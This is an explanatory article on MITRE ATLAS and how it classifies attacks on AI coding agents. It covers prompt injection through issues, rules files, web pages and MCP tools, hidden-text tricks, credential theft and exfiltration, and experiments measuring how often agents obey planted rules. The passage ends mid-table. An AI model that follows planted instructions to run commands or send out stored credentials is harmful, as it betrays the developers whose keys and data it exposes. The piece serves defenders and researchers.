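# How MITRE ATLAS describes attacks on coding assistants through repositories and issue trackers

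## What ATLAS is and how a coding assistant works

MITRE ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems) is a public catalogue of the goals and methods of people who attack AI systems. The MITRE Corporation, an American non-profit that does research for the US government, maintains it with help from companies and universities. Anyone can browse it online or download it as a data file for free. Each entry has a number beginning with "AML", so a security team and a software vendor can be sure they mean the same attack.

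Many of the entries apply to coding assistants, which are products that use a language model to suggest, edit or run code. They read a lot of text that their users did not write, including source files, documentation, bug reports and comments on proposed changes. Some also run commands. Someone who can add a few sentences to a repository (the shared store of a project's files) or an issue tracker (its list of bugs and requests) may therefore be able to steer an assistant that reads them and, if it runs commands, affect the machine it runs on.

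### How the catalogue is built

The largest unit in ATLAS is the tactic, which is the attacker's goal at a given stage, such as initial access, execution or persistence. Each tactic contains techniques, the methods attackers use to achieve that goal, and some techniques divide into sub-techniques. The website shows these in a matrix with the tactics as columns. *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* (2026), a guide from the security training body EC-Council, explains that ATLAS also includes mitigations and case studies. A mitigation is a defensive measure, which MITRE links to the techniques it counters. A case study describes one attack, technique by technique.

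A 2020 exercise at Microsoft illustrates how the parts fit together. CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide for security analysts, describes how the company's red team (staff who attack their own employer's systems to find weaknesses) attacked an internal model that allotted cloud resources automatically. The team queried the model through its ordinary interface until it could build a working copy. It then looked for inputs that the copy mishandled and used them to make the real model approve requests it should have refused. By the guide's definitions, the querying belongs to the tactic AI Model Access, the copy and the misleading inputs to AI Attack Staging, and the wrongly approved requests to Impact.

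No criminal took part in that attack, and yet it is a case study. CyberDefenders calls the case studies real attacks on real systems. EC-Council is more exact, and says that they include demonstrations by red teams. A reader who wants to know whether anyone uses a method in earnest needs something more, and MITRE supplied it in September 2025 with a field for "technique maturity", the level of evidence behind a technique's use. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines three values:

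- Feasible: someone has shown that the technique works in a research or academic setting.
- Demonstrated: the technique has proved effective in a red-team exercise, or in a demonstration on a realistic AI-enabled system.
- Realized: a threat actor has used the technique in a real-world incident against an AI-enabled system.

The labels show what kind of evidence exists for a technique, not how dangerous the technique is. One incident is enough for "realized", and a technique with that label may still fail most of the time. The label also applies to the technique as a whole. An incident with a customer-service chatbot could raise an entry to "realized" before anybody had used the technique on a coding assistant, so it is worth reading the case studies behind a label before relying on it.

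### From ATT&CK to ATLAS

ATLAS is modeled on ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. MITRE, Microsoft and other contributors released a first version in October 2020 as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, and it took the name ATLAS in 2021. When ATLAS launched that June, it had 16 tactics, 14 of them from ATT&CK (MITRE, 2021). The two tactics that ATLAS adds today are AI Model Access, which covers the attacker's level of access to the model, and AI Attack Staging, which covers preparations such as training a copy of the model or crafting misleading inputs.

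ATT&CK describes what intruders do to computers, networks, accounts and cloud services, while ATLAS describes what they do to the model and the software built on it. Many attacks require both to describe fully. If planted text misleads a coding agent and a command then runs on a developer's laptop, ATLAS covers the planted text and ATT&CK covers the command. ATT&CK also covers attackers who merely use AI as a tool. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) maps a year of Anthropic's investigations into such attackers onto ATT&CK.

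The two catalogues also differ in the evidence they accept. MITRE (2026) describes ATT&CK as grounded in real-world observations. ATLAS also accepts laboratory results, which it labels "feasible". This suits a young field in which researchers often find an attack before criminals do, but an ATLAS entry on its own is therefore weaker evidence of actual use than an ATT&CK entry.

The division between ATLAS and ATT&CK has recently become less clear. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), ATT&CK version 20, released on 13 October 2026, adds "AI-focused and AI-enabled Techniques". *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加* (三村, 2026), a report on a Japanese security news site, lists prompt injection and the removal of data by AI agents among them. The tactics that the two catalogues share have also begun to differ. In April MITRE split ATT&CK's Defense Evasion tactic in two, but the May release of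 ATLAS still listed it as one. Although prompt injection is now in both catalogues, ATLAS is still the more focused of the two and a complement to ATT&CK, as Thoughtworks' *MITRE ATLAS* (2026) describes it.

ATLAS has grown quickly, and most of the growth that matters for coding assistants is recent. The autumn 2025 release, data version 5.0.0, added a first set of entries written for agents. They came from Zenity, which sells security for AI agents and keeps its own open catalogue of attacks on them. Zenity counts 14 new techniques and sub-techniques, while MITRE's release notes list 15 because they include a sub-technique of prompt injection that is not on Zenity's list. Zenity's entries cover features that a simple chatbot may lack, such as memory that lasts between sessions, configuration files, tools and stored credentials. Zenity has a commercial interest in how seriously people take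 these attacks, which is one more reason to look at the maturity label and the case studies.

By the following spring, MITRE had moved to monthly releases and added a maturity filter to the website, Cunningham and Dotter (2026) reported on 6 May in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*. They say a joint project with member companies, begun in 2024, helped develop, update and expand the matrix by more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, 10 mitigations and 20 case studies.

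| Data version | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Mitigations | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0.0 (June 2021) | 16 | 30 | 17 | not stated | 13 |
| 5.0.0 (September 2025) | 15 | 66 | 46 | 26 | 33 |
| 5.1.0 (November 2025) | 16 | 84 | 56 | 32 | 42 |
| 2026.05 (May 2026) | 16 | 101 | about 69 | 35 | 57 |

The November row comes from Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, which cites MITRE's change log. For the last row, MITRE (2026) lists 101 techniques in a data file dated 27 May 2026, while EC-Council gives 170 in August. Both figures are right, because the total is about 170 including sub-techniques, as CyberDefenders explains. The figure of 35 mitigations comes from EC-Council, whose other totals match the May release. Because a new version is due every month, a count means little without its version number.

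### One step of a coding agent

A coding agent is a coding assistant that can call tools by itself in a loop, for example to read files, edit them or run commands. Following one through a single step of its work helps show where an attack can enter. Suppose a developer asks an agent to find out why a test fails.

The harness, the ordinary software around the model, first assembles the context, which is all the text the model will receive for this step. The context includes the vendor's standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the developer's request and the session history. If the repository has a rules file, which tells coding assistants how to behave in that repository, the harness automatically adds it to the context.

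The model reads the context and produces text, which may include an explanation for the developer, a tool call, or both. A tool call is a structured request that names a tool and gives its inputs, such as the file-reading tool and the location of the failing test. The model cannot open the file itself, and its request has no effect on the machine until the harness acts on it.

Before acting on a tool call, the harness runs a permission check, which compares the call with its settings. It then carries out the call, refuses it, or asks the developer to confirm it through an approval prompt. Often the agent can read project files freely but must ask before running a command. Users can tighten or loosen these settings.

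Once the call has passed, the harness runs the tool and adds the result, in this case the text of the test file, to the context. The next step starts from that longer context. The model might then call a tool to run the test and, once the error message is in the context, call another to edit a line. The loop ends when the model replies without calling a tool.

The model has no memory between steps, so the harness supplies the context each time. A sentence from the third file is still in the context at the thirtieth step unless the harness has shortened or summarised the history. The permission check covers the tool call but not the reasons behind it, so a request to install a software package looks the same whether the developer's words or a stranger's led to it.

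Many tools come from outside the harness. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, is a standard for connecting a model to outside tools and data. A separate program, the MCP server, provides access to an issue tracker, a database or a web browser. It sends the harness a list of its tools, with each tool's name, plain-language description and required inputs. The harness puts the descriptions into the context so that the model can choose among the tools. When the model calls a tool, the result also goes into the context. Each connected server therefore adds text written by the people who described the tools and by the people who wrote whatever the tools fetch, and the developer may not know any of them.

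### Three settings

How much harm a misled model can do depends on where the software runs and who is watching.

An editor assistant completes lines of code or answers questions inside a developer's code editor. Its context is mostly the open file and related files, and its output is text that the developer accepts or rejects. An attacker who influences the assistant can change what it suggests, but the suggested code runs only if the developer keeps it and executes it.

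A local agent with a terminal runs the whole loop on the developer's machine, usually under the developer's account. Its commands can reach whatever the developer can reach, including other projects, saved keys and the company's internal network, unless they run in a sandbox (an environment with limited access). In principle, the developer is present and can reject a bad action when the agent asks for approval.

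A code host is a service, such as GitHub, that stores repositories and runs build pipelines, which are automated jobs that begin on events such as a new issue or a pull request (a proposed change to the code). When one of these jobs runs an agent, there may be nobody for the agent to ask before it acts, so the project's maintainers have to decide in advance what it may do. The person who opens an issue may both start the agent and supply what it reads, and on a public project that can be anyone with an account. The job often has access to secrets, such as a token that lets it publish new versions of the software.

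The same product can be used in more than one of these settings. Many editors now include an agent with a terminal, and a program that a developer uses on a laptop may also run in the project's build pipeline. Readers learn little from a report that a product is vulnerable unless it also specifies the setting.

### Prompt injection, direct and indirect

Prompt injection means inserting instructions that make a model do something other than what the application's developers or users want. The attacker can type the instructions to the model, which is direct prompt injection, or place them in material that the model reads while doing someone else's task, which is indirect prompt injection.

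Direct and indirect injection differ in whose permissions the attacker gets to use. Direct injection requires access to the assistant, which insiders or testers may have. For example, testers from the security firm Mandiant got an assistant that managed code repositories to copy internal code to an outside account, according to Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026). An attacker using indirect injection doesn't need that access. They only have to write something that the assistant will later read, and the assistant then acts with the permissions of the person it is working for. The same article notes that attacks are expanding from direct prompts towards indirect injection.

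Most discussion of prompt injection assumed that the attacker was the user until Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) introduced the indirect form in *Not what you've signed up for*. They pointed out that an application that retrieves outside text lets whoever wrote that text try to manipulate the model. They demonstrated attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on code-completion tools, well before most coding assistants could run commands.

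The US standards agency NIST soon adopted the distinction between direct and indirect prompt injection, giving each its own section in the January 2024 edition of its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. It concluded that neither had a "comprehensive or foolproof solution". Willison (2024), in *6th January 2024*, objected that the edition treated jailbreaking, which means talking a model out of its safety rules, as a kind of prompt injection. The next edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), kept both forms and added the security of AI agents. NIST released a further edition, by Hamin and four co-authors (2026), as a draft for comment in November 2026.

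A complete fix has been hard to find because a language model receives instructions and data in the same sequence of text. Older software had a similar problem with databases, where an attacker could type a command into a form field and have the database run it. Programmers solved most of this problem by sending commands and user data separately, so that the database never interprets the data as a command. A language model has no such separation. The harness can mark each piece of text to show whether it came from the vendor, the user or a tool, and vendors train their models to give the first two more weight. But the markers are part of the same sequence, and the model follows them only because of its training. Good training makes this more reliable but does not guarantee it.

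Information about where a piece of text came from is also easily lost. If the model reads a planted instruction and repeats it in its summary or plan, the harness will record that text as the model's own words at the next step.

Programming makes the problem worse because a coding agent often has to follow instructions it finds in files. The documentation explains how to build the project, the rules file sets out the house style, and the issue describes the change somebody wants. A developer who tells an agent to fix an issue is asking it to take direction from whoever wrote that issue. An agent that ignored every instruction outside the developer's own message would avoid much of this risk but could hardly do the job. The agent has to judge which instructions in a file belong to the task, and an attacker can write the file to influence that judgement.

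## The ATLAS entries that apply to coding assistants

ATLAS has no category for coding assistants. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), the data file behind the website, tags each technique with one or more of four platforms: Predictive AI, Generative AI, Agentic AI and Enterprise. An attack on a coding assistant can involve entries from the last three, so the tags are a poor way to find the relevant entries. Someone who looks only at Agentic AI will miss Malicious Package and Drive-by Compromise, which MITRE tags only as Enterprise.

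The table covers the entries that matter most when an attack comes through a repository, an issue tracker or a connected tool. The maturity labels come from the July 2026 release. Where there is a dash, readers can find the label on MITRE's site. RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a store of documents and adds the best matches to the context.

| Tactic | Number | Entry | Maturity | Meaning for a coding assistant |
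|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resource Development | AML.T0060 | Publish Hallucinated Entities | Demonstrated | A model invents a package name, and the attacker registers a real package under it. |
| Resource Development | AML.T0104 | Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool | – | The attacker publishes a tool, such as an MCP server, for developers to connect to their agents. |
| Initial Access | AML.T0010.005 | AI Supply Chain Compromise: AI Agent Tool | Realized | A malicious or compromised tool reaches the developer through a code host, a package registry or a remote service. |
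| Initial Access | AML.T0093 | Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application | – | The attacker plants text through a channel open to outsiders, such as an issue form. |
| Initial Access | AML.T0078 | Drive-by Compromise | Demonstrated | The agent fetches a web page that contains instructions for it. |
| Execution | AML.T0051 | LLM Prompt Injection | Realized | The model follows the attacker's instructions. |
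| Execution | AML.T0051.000 | Direct | Realized | The attacker gives the instructions as a user of the assistant. |
| Execution | AML.T0051.001 | Indirect | Demonstrated | The instructions are in a file, issue, web page or tool result that the model reads. |
| Execution | AML.T0051.002 | Triggered | Demonstrated | An event, such as a new issue, sets off the injection. |
| Execution | AML.T0053 | AI Agent Tool Invocation | Demonstrated | The attacker gets the agent to use its tools, including the terminal. |
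| Execution | AML.T0011.001 | User Execution: Malicious Package | Realized | The developer imports a harmful package, perhaps on the assistant's advice. |
| Execution | AML.T0011.002 | User Execution: Poisoned AI Agent Tool | Realized | The agent calls a poisoned tool, which runs hidden code or returns misleading text. |
| Persistence | AML.T0080 | AI Agent Context Poisoning | Demonstrated | The attacker's text stays in what the model reads, in memory (.000) or in a conversation (.001). |
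| Persistence | AML.T0081 | Modify AI Agent Configuration | Demonstrated | The attacker changes the agent's settings or standing instructions. |
| Persistence | AML.T0070 | RAG Poisoning | Demonstrated | The attacker gets a document into an index that the assistant searches. |
| Persistence | AML.T0099 | AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning | – | The attacker leaves text where one of the agent's tools will fetch it. |
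| Persistence | AML.T0110 | AI Agent Tool Poisoning | – | The attacker alters a tool's description, code or responses. |
| Persistence | AML.T0061 | LLM Prompt Self-Replication | Demonstrated | The model copies the attacker's instructions into its own output, where other models may read them. |
| Defense Evasion | AML.T0068 | LLM Prompt Obfuscation | Demonstrated | The attacker hides instructions from human reviewers or automatic filters. |
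| Credential Access | AML.T0083 | Credentials from AI Agent Configuration | Demonstrated | The attacker takes keys and tokens stored in the agent's settings. |
| Discovery | AML.T0084 | Discover AI Agent Configuration | Demonstrated | The attacker learns which tools, data and triggers the agent has. |
| Collection | AML.T0085 | Data from AI Services | Demonstrated | The agent gathers data that the attacker could not reach directly. |
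| Command and Control | AML.T0108 | AI Agent | – | The attacker gives the agent orders from a distance and keeps doing so. |
| Exfiltration | AML.T0086 | Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation | Realized | The agent sends data out through a tool that can write, post or upload. |
| Exfiltration | AML.T0077 | LLM Response Rendering | Demonstrated | The assistant's reply makes the developer's software send data out when it displays the reply. |
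| Impact | AML.T0101 | Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation | – | The agent deletes files or cloud resources with its own tools. |

ATLAS names and numbers change between releases. Until September 2025 MITRE called T0053 LLM Plugin Compromise, and older reports still use that name. T0104, the entry for tools, also needs checking because its number may have changed. MITRE added it in February 2026, but by July the publication of poisoned datasets and poisoned models shared a number, T0115.

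Six of the labelled entries are "realized", and none is only "feasible". Of the six, Malicious Package, Poisoned AI Agent Tool and the supply-chain entry concern something the victim installs or connects, and a fourth covers data theft through an agent's tools. The other two are prompt injection as a whole (T0051) and its direct form. Indirect injection, the form that matters most for text in repositories and issues, was still only "demonstrated" in July. A vendor that cites the T0051 label as proof of real attacks through planted text is therefore claiming more than MITRE had accepted by then.

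MITRE's example of a poisoned tool is a malicious MCP server that took private user data. The analysis MITRE cites, by the security firm Koi, concerns a server for the email service Postmark. The incident shows that attackers publish poisoned tools and that people install them. A coding agent can connect to such a server as easily as an office assistant can, but the incident is not an example of an attacker breaking into a software project through its coding agent.

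### Execution can come before any command

ATLAS lists T0051 under Execution, as does PromptRiskDB, a third-party copy of ATLAS. This can confuse people used to ordinary incident reports, where execution means the attacker's code has run on a machine. MITRE defines the ATLAS tactic in much the same way, as techniques that "result in adversary-controlled code running on a local or remote system".

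Prompt injection fits that definition only loosely. MITRE's *LLM Prompt Injection* (T0051) requires only that a malicious prompt cause the model to act in unintended ways, which a model can do without calling a tool. For example, a comment in a source file might cause an editor assistant to recommend an outdated encryption method. T0051 would then apply, even though no code has run and the developer may still reject the suggestion.

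If the model then requests a tool, T0053 also applies. If that tool is a terminal, the command that runs also falls under ATT&CK's Command and Scripting Interpreter (T1059). An incident report that lists only T0051 shows that the attacker misled the model, but not whether anything happened on the machine. T0053 is more useful to a responder deciding whether to replace a developer's keys or rebuild a laptop.

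MITRE also describes prompt injection as a possible "initial access vector to the LLM", so the same entry can cover how an attacker first gains access. The choice of tactic makes more sense if one treats the model as the target machine and the text in its context as the program, because a model that follows a planted instruction has then already executed something. But even then, the attacker still has to get a tool call through the harness to reach any files or credentials.

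### One instruction in five places

Suppose an attacker writes an instruction telling the agent to copy a project's saved keys to an outside address. The right ATLAS entry depends on where the instruction sits. Usually more than one entry applies, because some describe how the text arrived, some what the model did with it, and some how long it stays.

An attacker who uses a public form to put an instruction in a project's issue tracker is using Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application (T0093). If a developer later asks an agent to look at the issue and the model follows the instruction, that is indirect injection (T0051.001). On some projects, a new issue automatically starts an agent in the build pipeline. Triggered (T0051.002) fits that case better, since MITRE defines it by the user action or event that sets off the injection. MITRE notes that the text may already be in the victim's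 environment because of T0093.

When an attack arrives in a retrieved document, the ATLAS entry depends on how the agent gets the document. A web page that the agent fetches for the user falls under Drive-by Compromise (T0078). ATT&CK uses the same name for websites that attack a visitor's browser. A document in a search index falls under RAG Poisoning (T0070). If one of the agent's tools fetches the document from a shared drive or a wiki, AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning (T0099) fits. In all three cases, T0051.001 also applies once the model follows the attacker's text.

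T0093 and T0099 overlap. An issue that an agent reads through an MCP server was submitted through a public form, and it is also data that a tool fetches. T0093 better explains how an outsider got the text in, and T0099 better explains why the text can affect every agent that uses the tool until somebody removes that text.

Some assistants save notes from one session in memory and add them to the context of later ones. ATLAS classifies an attacker's instruction among those notes as Context Poisoning: Memory (T0080.000). The attacker seldom needs direct access to the memory store, because the model will often save what a conversation tells it to save. An indirect injection can therefore put the instruction in memory, where it remains for later sessions. Context Poisoning: Thread (T0080.001) covers an instruction that stays in the history of one conversation, which can last a long time and involve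 more than one person. In MITRE's example, a single malicious message in a shared Slack channel changes how an agent later behaves towards the other participants.

ATLAS calls an attacker's change to an assistant's settings file Modify AI Agent Configuration (T0081). The technique includes changes to the system prompt, knowledge sources, the settings of connected tools and the controls that keep a person involved. The change remains after the running agent stops, and it affects every agent that shares the file.

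Rules files are a borderline case because the model reads them as text, like an issue, but the harness loads them in every session, like settings. If an attacker adds an instruction to a rules file, T0081 covers the lasting change and T0051.001 covers the model following the instruction. But if the attacker changes a setting that only the harness reads, and that setting determines which actions need approval, the attack doesn't depend on the model following an instruction, so training the model to resist injection doesn't protect against it.

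An attack through a tool description falls under AI Agent Tool Poisoning (T0110), which also covers hidden code inside a tool and deliberately poisoned responses from it. Three other entries have similar names because they describe different stages of an attack with such a tool. The attacker publishes it (T0104), it reaches the victim through the supply chain (T0010.005), and the victim's agent calls it (T0011.002). An analyst who knows only that a developer connected a malicious MCP server can use T0010.005, but T0011.002 requires evidence that the agent called the tool.

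A sixth possibility, added in July, applies to teams that run open-weight models on their own machines. The model file may also contain the template that arranges the model's context. An attacker who alters the template can add the instruction to every request without changing the model's weights. MITRE calls this Modify Prompt Construction Logic (T0018.003) and labels it "demonstrated". A search of the repository would not find the instruction, because it is in the model file.

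### Entries that share a file or a tool

Three entries concern the agent's configuration. T0081 applies when an attacker changes it, T0084 when the attacker reads it to learn what the agent can do, and T0083 when the attacker takes credentials stored in it. Reading a single file can count as both T0084 and T0083. MITRE says developers often keep credentials in these files for convenience, even though dedicated stores for secrets exist.

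The sub-techniques of T0084 are more informative than the parent technique and cover the knowledge the agent can draw on, its tool definitions, its activation triggers and its call chains, which are paths in the software from something a user or model writes to a function that runs code. Activation triggers matter most on a public code host because the files that define a project's build pipeline are usually public too. An outsider may be able to see which events start the agent without breaking into anything.

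Data from AI Services (T0085) and Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation (T0086) describe two steps of a data theft. A coding agent carries out the first when it reads a private repository on the attacker's behalf, and the second when it posts the contents in a public pull request. The tool it uses to post them may be legitimate. LLM Response Rendering (T0077) exfiltrates data without a tool. The assistant's reply contains a reference to an image on the attacker's server, with the stolen data in the address, and the chat window sends the data when it loads the image. To fix T0077, the software that displays replies should therefore not load images from arbitrary addresses.

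T0086, T0101 and T0108 can look like special cases of T0053, because the attacker works through an agent in each. Using the narrower entry shows the reader what the attacker gained. T0086 means data left the system, and T0101 means the agent destroyed something. T0108 means the agent kept following the attacker's commands, so a responder has to look for a continuing connection as well as damage.

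ATLAS also separates prompt injection from jailbreaking (T0054). An attack on a coding agent may not need a jailbreak, because installing a package or editing a build file is ordinary work that the model's safety rules don't prohibit. The problem is that the request comes from an attacker instead of the user.

### Case studies on coding tools

Three ATLAS case studies are about coding assistants in the narrow sense:

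- AML.CS0041, the Rules File Backdoor, is a demonstration by the firm Pillar Security that hidden text in a shared rules file can lead assistants to write harmful code.
- AML.CS0045 is a demonstration in which a web page led the agent in Cursor, a code editor, to try to send out stored credentials.
- AML.CS0047 concerns an attacker who got a destructive prompt into a released version of Amazon's Q extension for the VS Code editor.

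Later case studies from 2026 are about OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs commands on its owner's computer. It is a general assistant, but it has the same parts as a local coding agent, and some users program with it.

- In OpenClaw Command & Control via Prompt Injection, dated 3 February 2026, researchers at HiddenLayer used instructions in a web page to bring the agent under outside control. PromptRiskDB lists it as an exercise.
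- Another OpenClaw case study concerns control interfaces that owners had left exposed to the internet.

CS0045 shows how several entries combine in one attack. Researchers at Backslash Security built an MCP server that could fetch the text of web pages, and connected it to Cursor. They prepared a web page containing instructions for the agent. When the user asked Cursor to fetch it, the server returned the page's text as a tool result, and the harness added it to the context. The model treated the planted instructions as part of its task and requested a terminal command that would send the agent's configuration file, including the credentials in it, to the researchers.

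Cursor asked the user for approval before running the command, so a user who read the request carefully could have stopped the attack. The demonstration shows that the full attack was possible, but not how often the model would follow such a page or how often users would approve the command.

In the table's terms, the page is a drive-by compromise (T0078), the model following the page's instructions is indirect injection (T0051.001), and the terminal request is tool invocation (T0053). The target was the credentials in the agent's configuration (T0083). Tool poisoning does not fit, even though MITRE's title for the case study names the MCP server as the means. The server returned the text of a page, as described, and whoever wrote the page supplied the hostile text. Checking the server's code before connecting it would therefore have found nothing wrong. Keeping credentials out of the configuration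 file or restricting where the terminal could send data would have limited what the attacker could steal.

Of the three case studies on coding assistants, only CS0047 involved a real intruder. The intruder changed the product before it reached users, which is a different problem from a stranger's comment in an issue tracker.

### Gaps in the matrix

The July release of ATLAS still has no separate entry for MCP, which has drawn complaints, but this matters less than it did because other entries cover some of the main worries about MCP. In March 2026 MITRE added an entry on the supply chain for agent tools (T0010.005), which is largely about MCP. It mentions thousands of publicly available servers, hubs that index them, and agents that connect to remotely hosted ones. It also covers tools that change how an agent uses its other tools. Under T0086, MITRE describes how a poisoned tool can alter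 what a separate, legitimate tool sends and where it sends it.

Because ATLAS classifies by function, the same entry applies to a plug-in or a downloadable skill, and it will still apply if another standard replaces MCP. But nobody can filter the matrix for MCP or count the incidents that involve it. Weaknesses in how a harness and a server identify each other are also harder to place. MITRE lists one of them, an agent that accepts connections from any website because it doesn't check where they come from, under Malicious Link (T0011.003). A reader looking for problems with agent connections is unlikely to look there.

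The other complaint, that ATLAS barely covers movement from one agent to another, is more justified. MITRE created the Lateral Movement tactic in October 2025. Its definition is mostly about infrastructure, such as model registries, vector databases, notebooks and training pipelines. It also mentions agents, as valuable targets that often have more permissions than ordinary user accounts. But the entries that come closest to describing an instruction spreading between agents are under Persistence. Self-replication (T0061) covers a prompt that a model repeats in its output and so passes to other models. Thread poisoning covers agents in shared conversations, and T0081 covers agents that share a configuration.

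None of these entries quite describes a common arrangement in software projects, in which one agent writes a pull request and another reviews it. If planted text leads the first agent to put misleading instructions in the pull request description, the second may follow them. An analyst can record this as two indirect injections, with T0061 if the text copied itself, but no entry covers the handover between the agents. A defender would want to intervene at that point, for instance by having the second agent treat the first one's writing as untrusted.

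There is also little testing material. MITRE (2026) has begun to produce playbooks that defenders can use to rehearse attacks on AI systems, and the initial scenarios included prompt injection against organisational chatbots. A team that wants to rehearse an attack through an issue tracker will probably have to build much of the exercise itself.

### What ATT&CK version 20 adds

The October 2026 release of ATT&CK has two techniques that apply directly to coding assistants: Indirect Prompt Injection (T1698) and Direct Prompt Injection (T1699). *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix*, Rees's study aid based on that release, lists both as new techniques under Execution. Thus in ATT&CK, as in ATLAS, a model following injected instructions can count as execution. ATT&CK gives the two techniques separate numbers without a parent entry, and the matrix has no counterpart to the ATLAS entry Triggered.

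A security team that already uses ATT&CK can now record more of an attack there. If text in an issue misleads an agent and the agent then runs a command, the team can list T1698 followed by T1059. If the agent was working in a build pipeline, Poisoned Pipeline Execution (T1677), which predates this release, may also apply. The Japanese news report lists data exfiltration by AI agents among the additions, which would correspond to T0086 in ATLAS.

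Version 20 adds only a few techniques, and not all of them concern AI. MITRE counts 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for enterprise systems, up from the 222 and 475 it gave for version 19 in April. In the matrix that Rees reproduces, no new technique appears under Persistence, so a team that finds a planted instruction in an agent's memory or rules file will still need T0080 or T0081 from ATLAS. The number of enterprise mitigations stayed at 44, and ATLAS remains the place to look for defences specific to AI systems.

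Version 20 of ATT&CK may matter more as evidence, because MITRE bases ATT&CK on real-world observations and presents the release as expanded coverage of recent adversary activity. The inclusion of indirect prompt injection suggests that MITRE now regards it as something attackers do, although three months earlier its ATLAS label was still "demonstrated". The two catalogues have different release dates and rules, so the label may simply be out of date. The new entry also doesn't show that attackers targeted coding assistants, since they can plant instructions for email assistants, chatbots and security products that use a language model.

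The release also includes a campaign in which intruders used AI to help breach Mexican government infrastructure, but that campaign is not evidence about attacks on coding assistants.

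## Injection through repository files

Text that comes with a cloned project can reach the model in two ways. The harness automatically loads some files, chiefly rules files, at the start of a session. Other files, such as the README, source files with comments, documentation and dependencies, enter the context only when the agent opens them. An attacker who controls an automatically loaded file therefore depends much less on which files the agent opens. Experiments on poisoned repositories are hard to compare without knowing which kind of file the researchers used.

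### Loaded automatically or read on demand

*Beyond the Payload* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that coding assistants load rules files and any skills (folders of instructions for particular kinds of work) into the context before the first call to the model. The model therefore receives an instruction planted in a rules file without having to choose the file or call a tool to read it.

A rules file also has more authority than most text in a repository. Developers use it to set naming conventions, preferred libraries and ways of testing, and they expect the model to comply. A model trained to disregard instructions in web pages has less reason to disregard those in a rules file, because the file is meant to instruct it.

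Hostile rules can arrive with a cloned project or from a public collection. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Your AI, My Shell* that developers often import rules files from the internet. The paper's tests used a collection with more than 33,000 stars on GitHub. Developers may not check a long file line by line, so an attacker may not need to hide anything in it.

Text that the agent reads on demand enters its context through individual tool calls. The agent receives file names when it lists a folder, and whatever the authors wrote when it opens the README or looks up how an installed package works. Text planted in a file has no effect if the agent never opens that file. In one set of experiments by Zhu and colleagues, the agent Codex read the planted file in 86% of runs when its task was to install the project, and in 72% when its task was to run the project's tests.

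The harness decides which files load automatically, so these can differ between products and versions. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in the Windsurf editor, whose harness added a file's name to the prompt. An instruction in the name alone could make the assistant send data out, with no action by the user. The paper also reports that Cursor up to version 1.7 loaded a project's rules files automatically, which, combined with permissive settings, could let an attacker run commands. The later section on execution covers settings that take effect when a developer opens a project, and a demonstration by Mozilla's 0DIN programme.

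The two routes require different defenses. A team can list the files its harness loads automatically and review every change to them as carefully as a change to the code, but it cannot do this for everything an agent might open.

### Text that only the model sees

GitHub displays a README or an issue as a formatted page, but most agents receive the raw text behind it. Some of that text never appears on the page. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched for four ways of hiding it:

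- HTML comments, which are notes in the source of a page that GitHub never displays.
- Unicode characters that have no visible shape or that change the order in which text appears.
- Mathematical formulas in the same colour as the background.
- Style instructions that hide part of a page. GitHub removes these, but package registries and documentation sites that show the same README may obey them.

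An HTML comment doesn't appear on the project's web page, but anyone who opens the file in a text editor can see it. Invisible characters don't show up in a text editor either, so finding them takes a tool that flags them. ATLAS covers both under LLM Prompt Obfuscation (T0068). The Rules File Backdoor, described in the section on generated code, hid text in a rules file.

Hidden text aimed at AI agents on GitHub is nearly always in HTML comments, although researchers who demonstrate attacks have focused mostly on invisible characters. Nakibly and Babo examined the READMEs of the two million most-starred repositories and found hidden text of some kind in 102,355 of them, about 5%. Only 107 had hidden text aimed at AI agents, and in 105 of those it was in an HTML comment.

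They also decoded all 1,797 passages with invisible characters by hand. Almost all were legitimate, including parts of emoji, Persian and Arabic spelling, and leftovers from copying and pasting. One was an instruction for agents reading the README to praise a particular contributor. Nearly all alarms from a scanner that flagged every invisible character would therefore be false. Removing HTML comments before the agent reads a page would catch far more hidden instructions, but would also remove notes that projects leave for agents on purpose. Nakibly and Babo recommend filtering by author instead, so that the agent still receives hidden notes from the project's own members.

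### How often a planted rule works

The 2025 study by Liu and colleagues tested rules files on a large scale. Their framework, AIShellJack, opens a code editor, loads a project with a poisoned rules file, gives the assistant an ordinary request and records the commands the assistant runs.

Liu and colleagues prepared 314 payloads, each an instruction to do something an attacker might want. The payloads cover 70 ATT&CK techniques and come from Atomic Red Team, an open library of small tests that defenders use to check their monitoring. The researchers removed words that revealed a hostile purpose and presented each action as a routine part of the work. Most payloads described the action in ordinary language and left the model to work out the command, so a reviewer who searched the rules file only for suspicious commands could miss them.

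The researchers put the payloads into five rules files and paired each file with a real open-source project of 1,400 to 10,000 lines. The projects were written in TypeScript, Python, C++ and JavaScript. The researchers tested Cursor 1.2.2 and GitHub Copilot in Visual Studio Code 1.102. In Cursor they mainly used Auto mode, which picks a model for the user, and in both editors they also tried Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The assistant had three minutes to carry out a request to refactor the project (reorganise its code) according to the rules, and it could run any command without asking for approval.

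Cursor's Auto mode followed the planted instruction in 66.9% to 84.1% of runs, depending on the project. The researchers tried the other combinations only on the TypeScript project, with these results:

| Editor | Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Auto mode | 83.4% |
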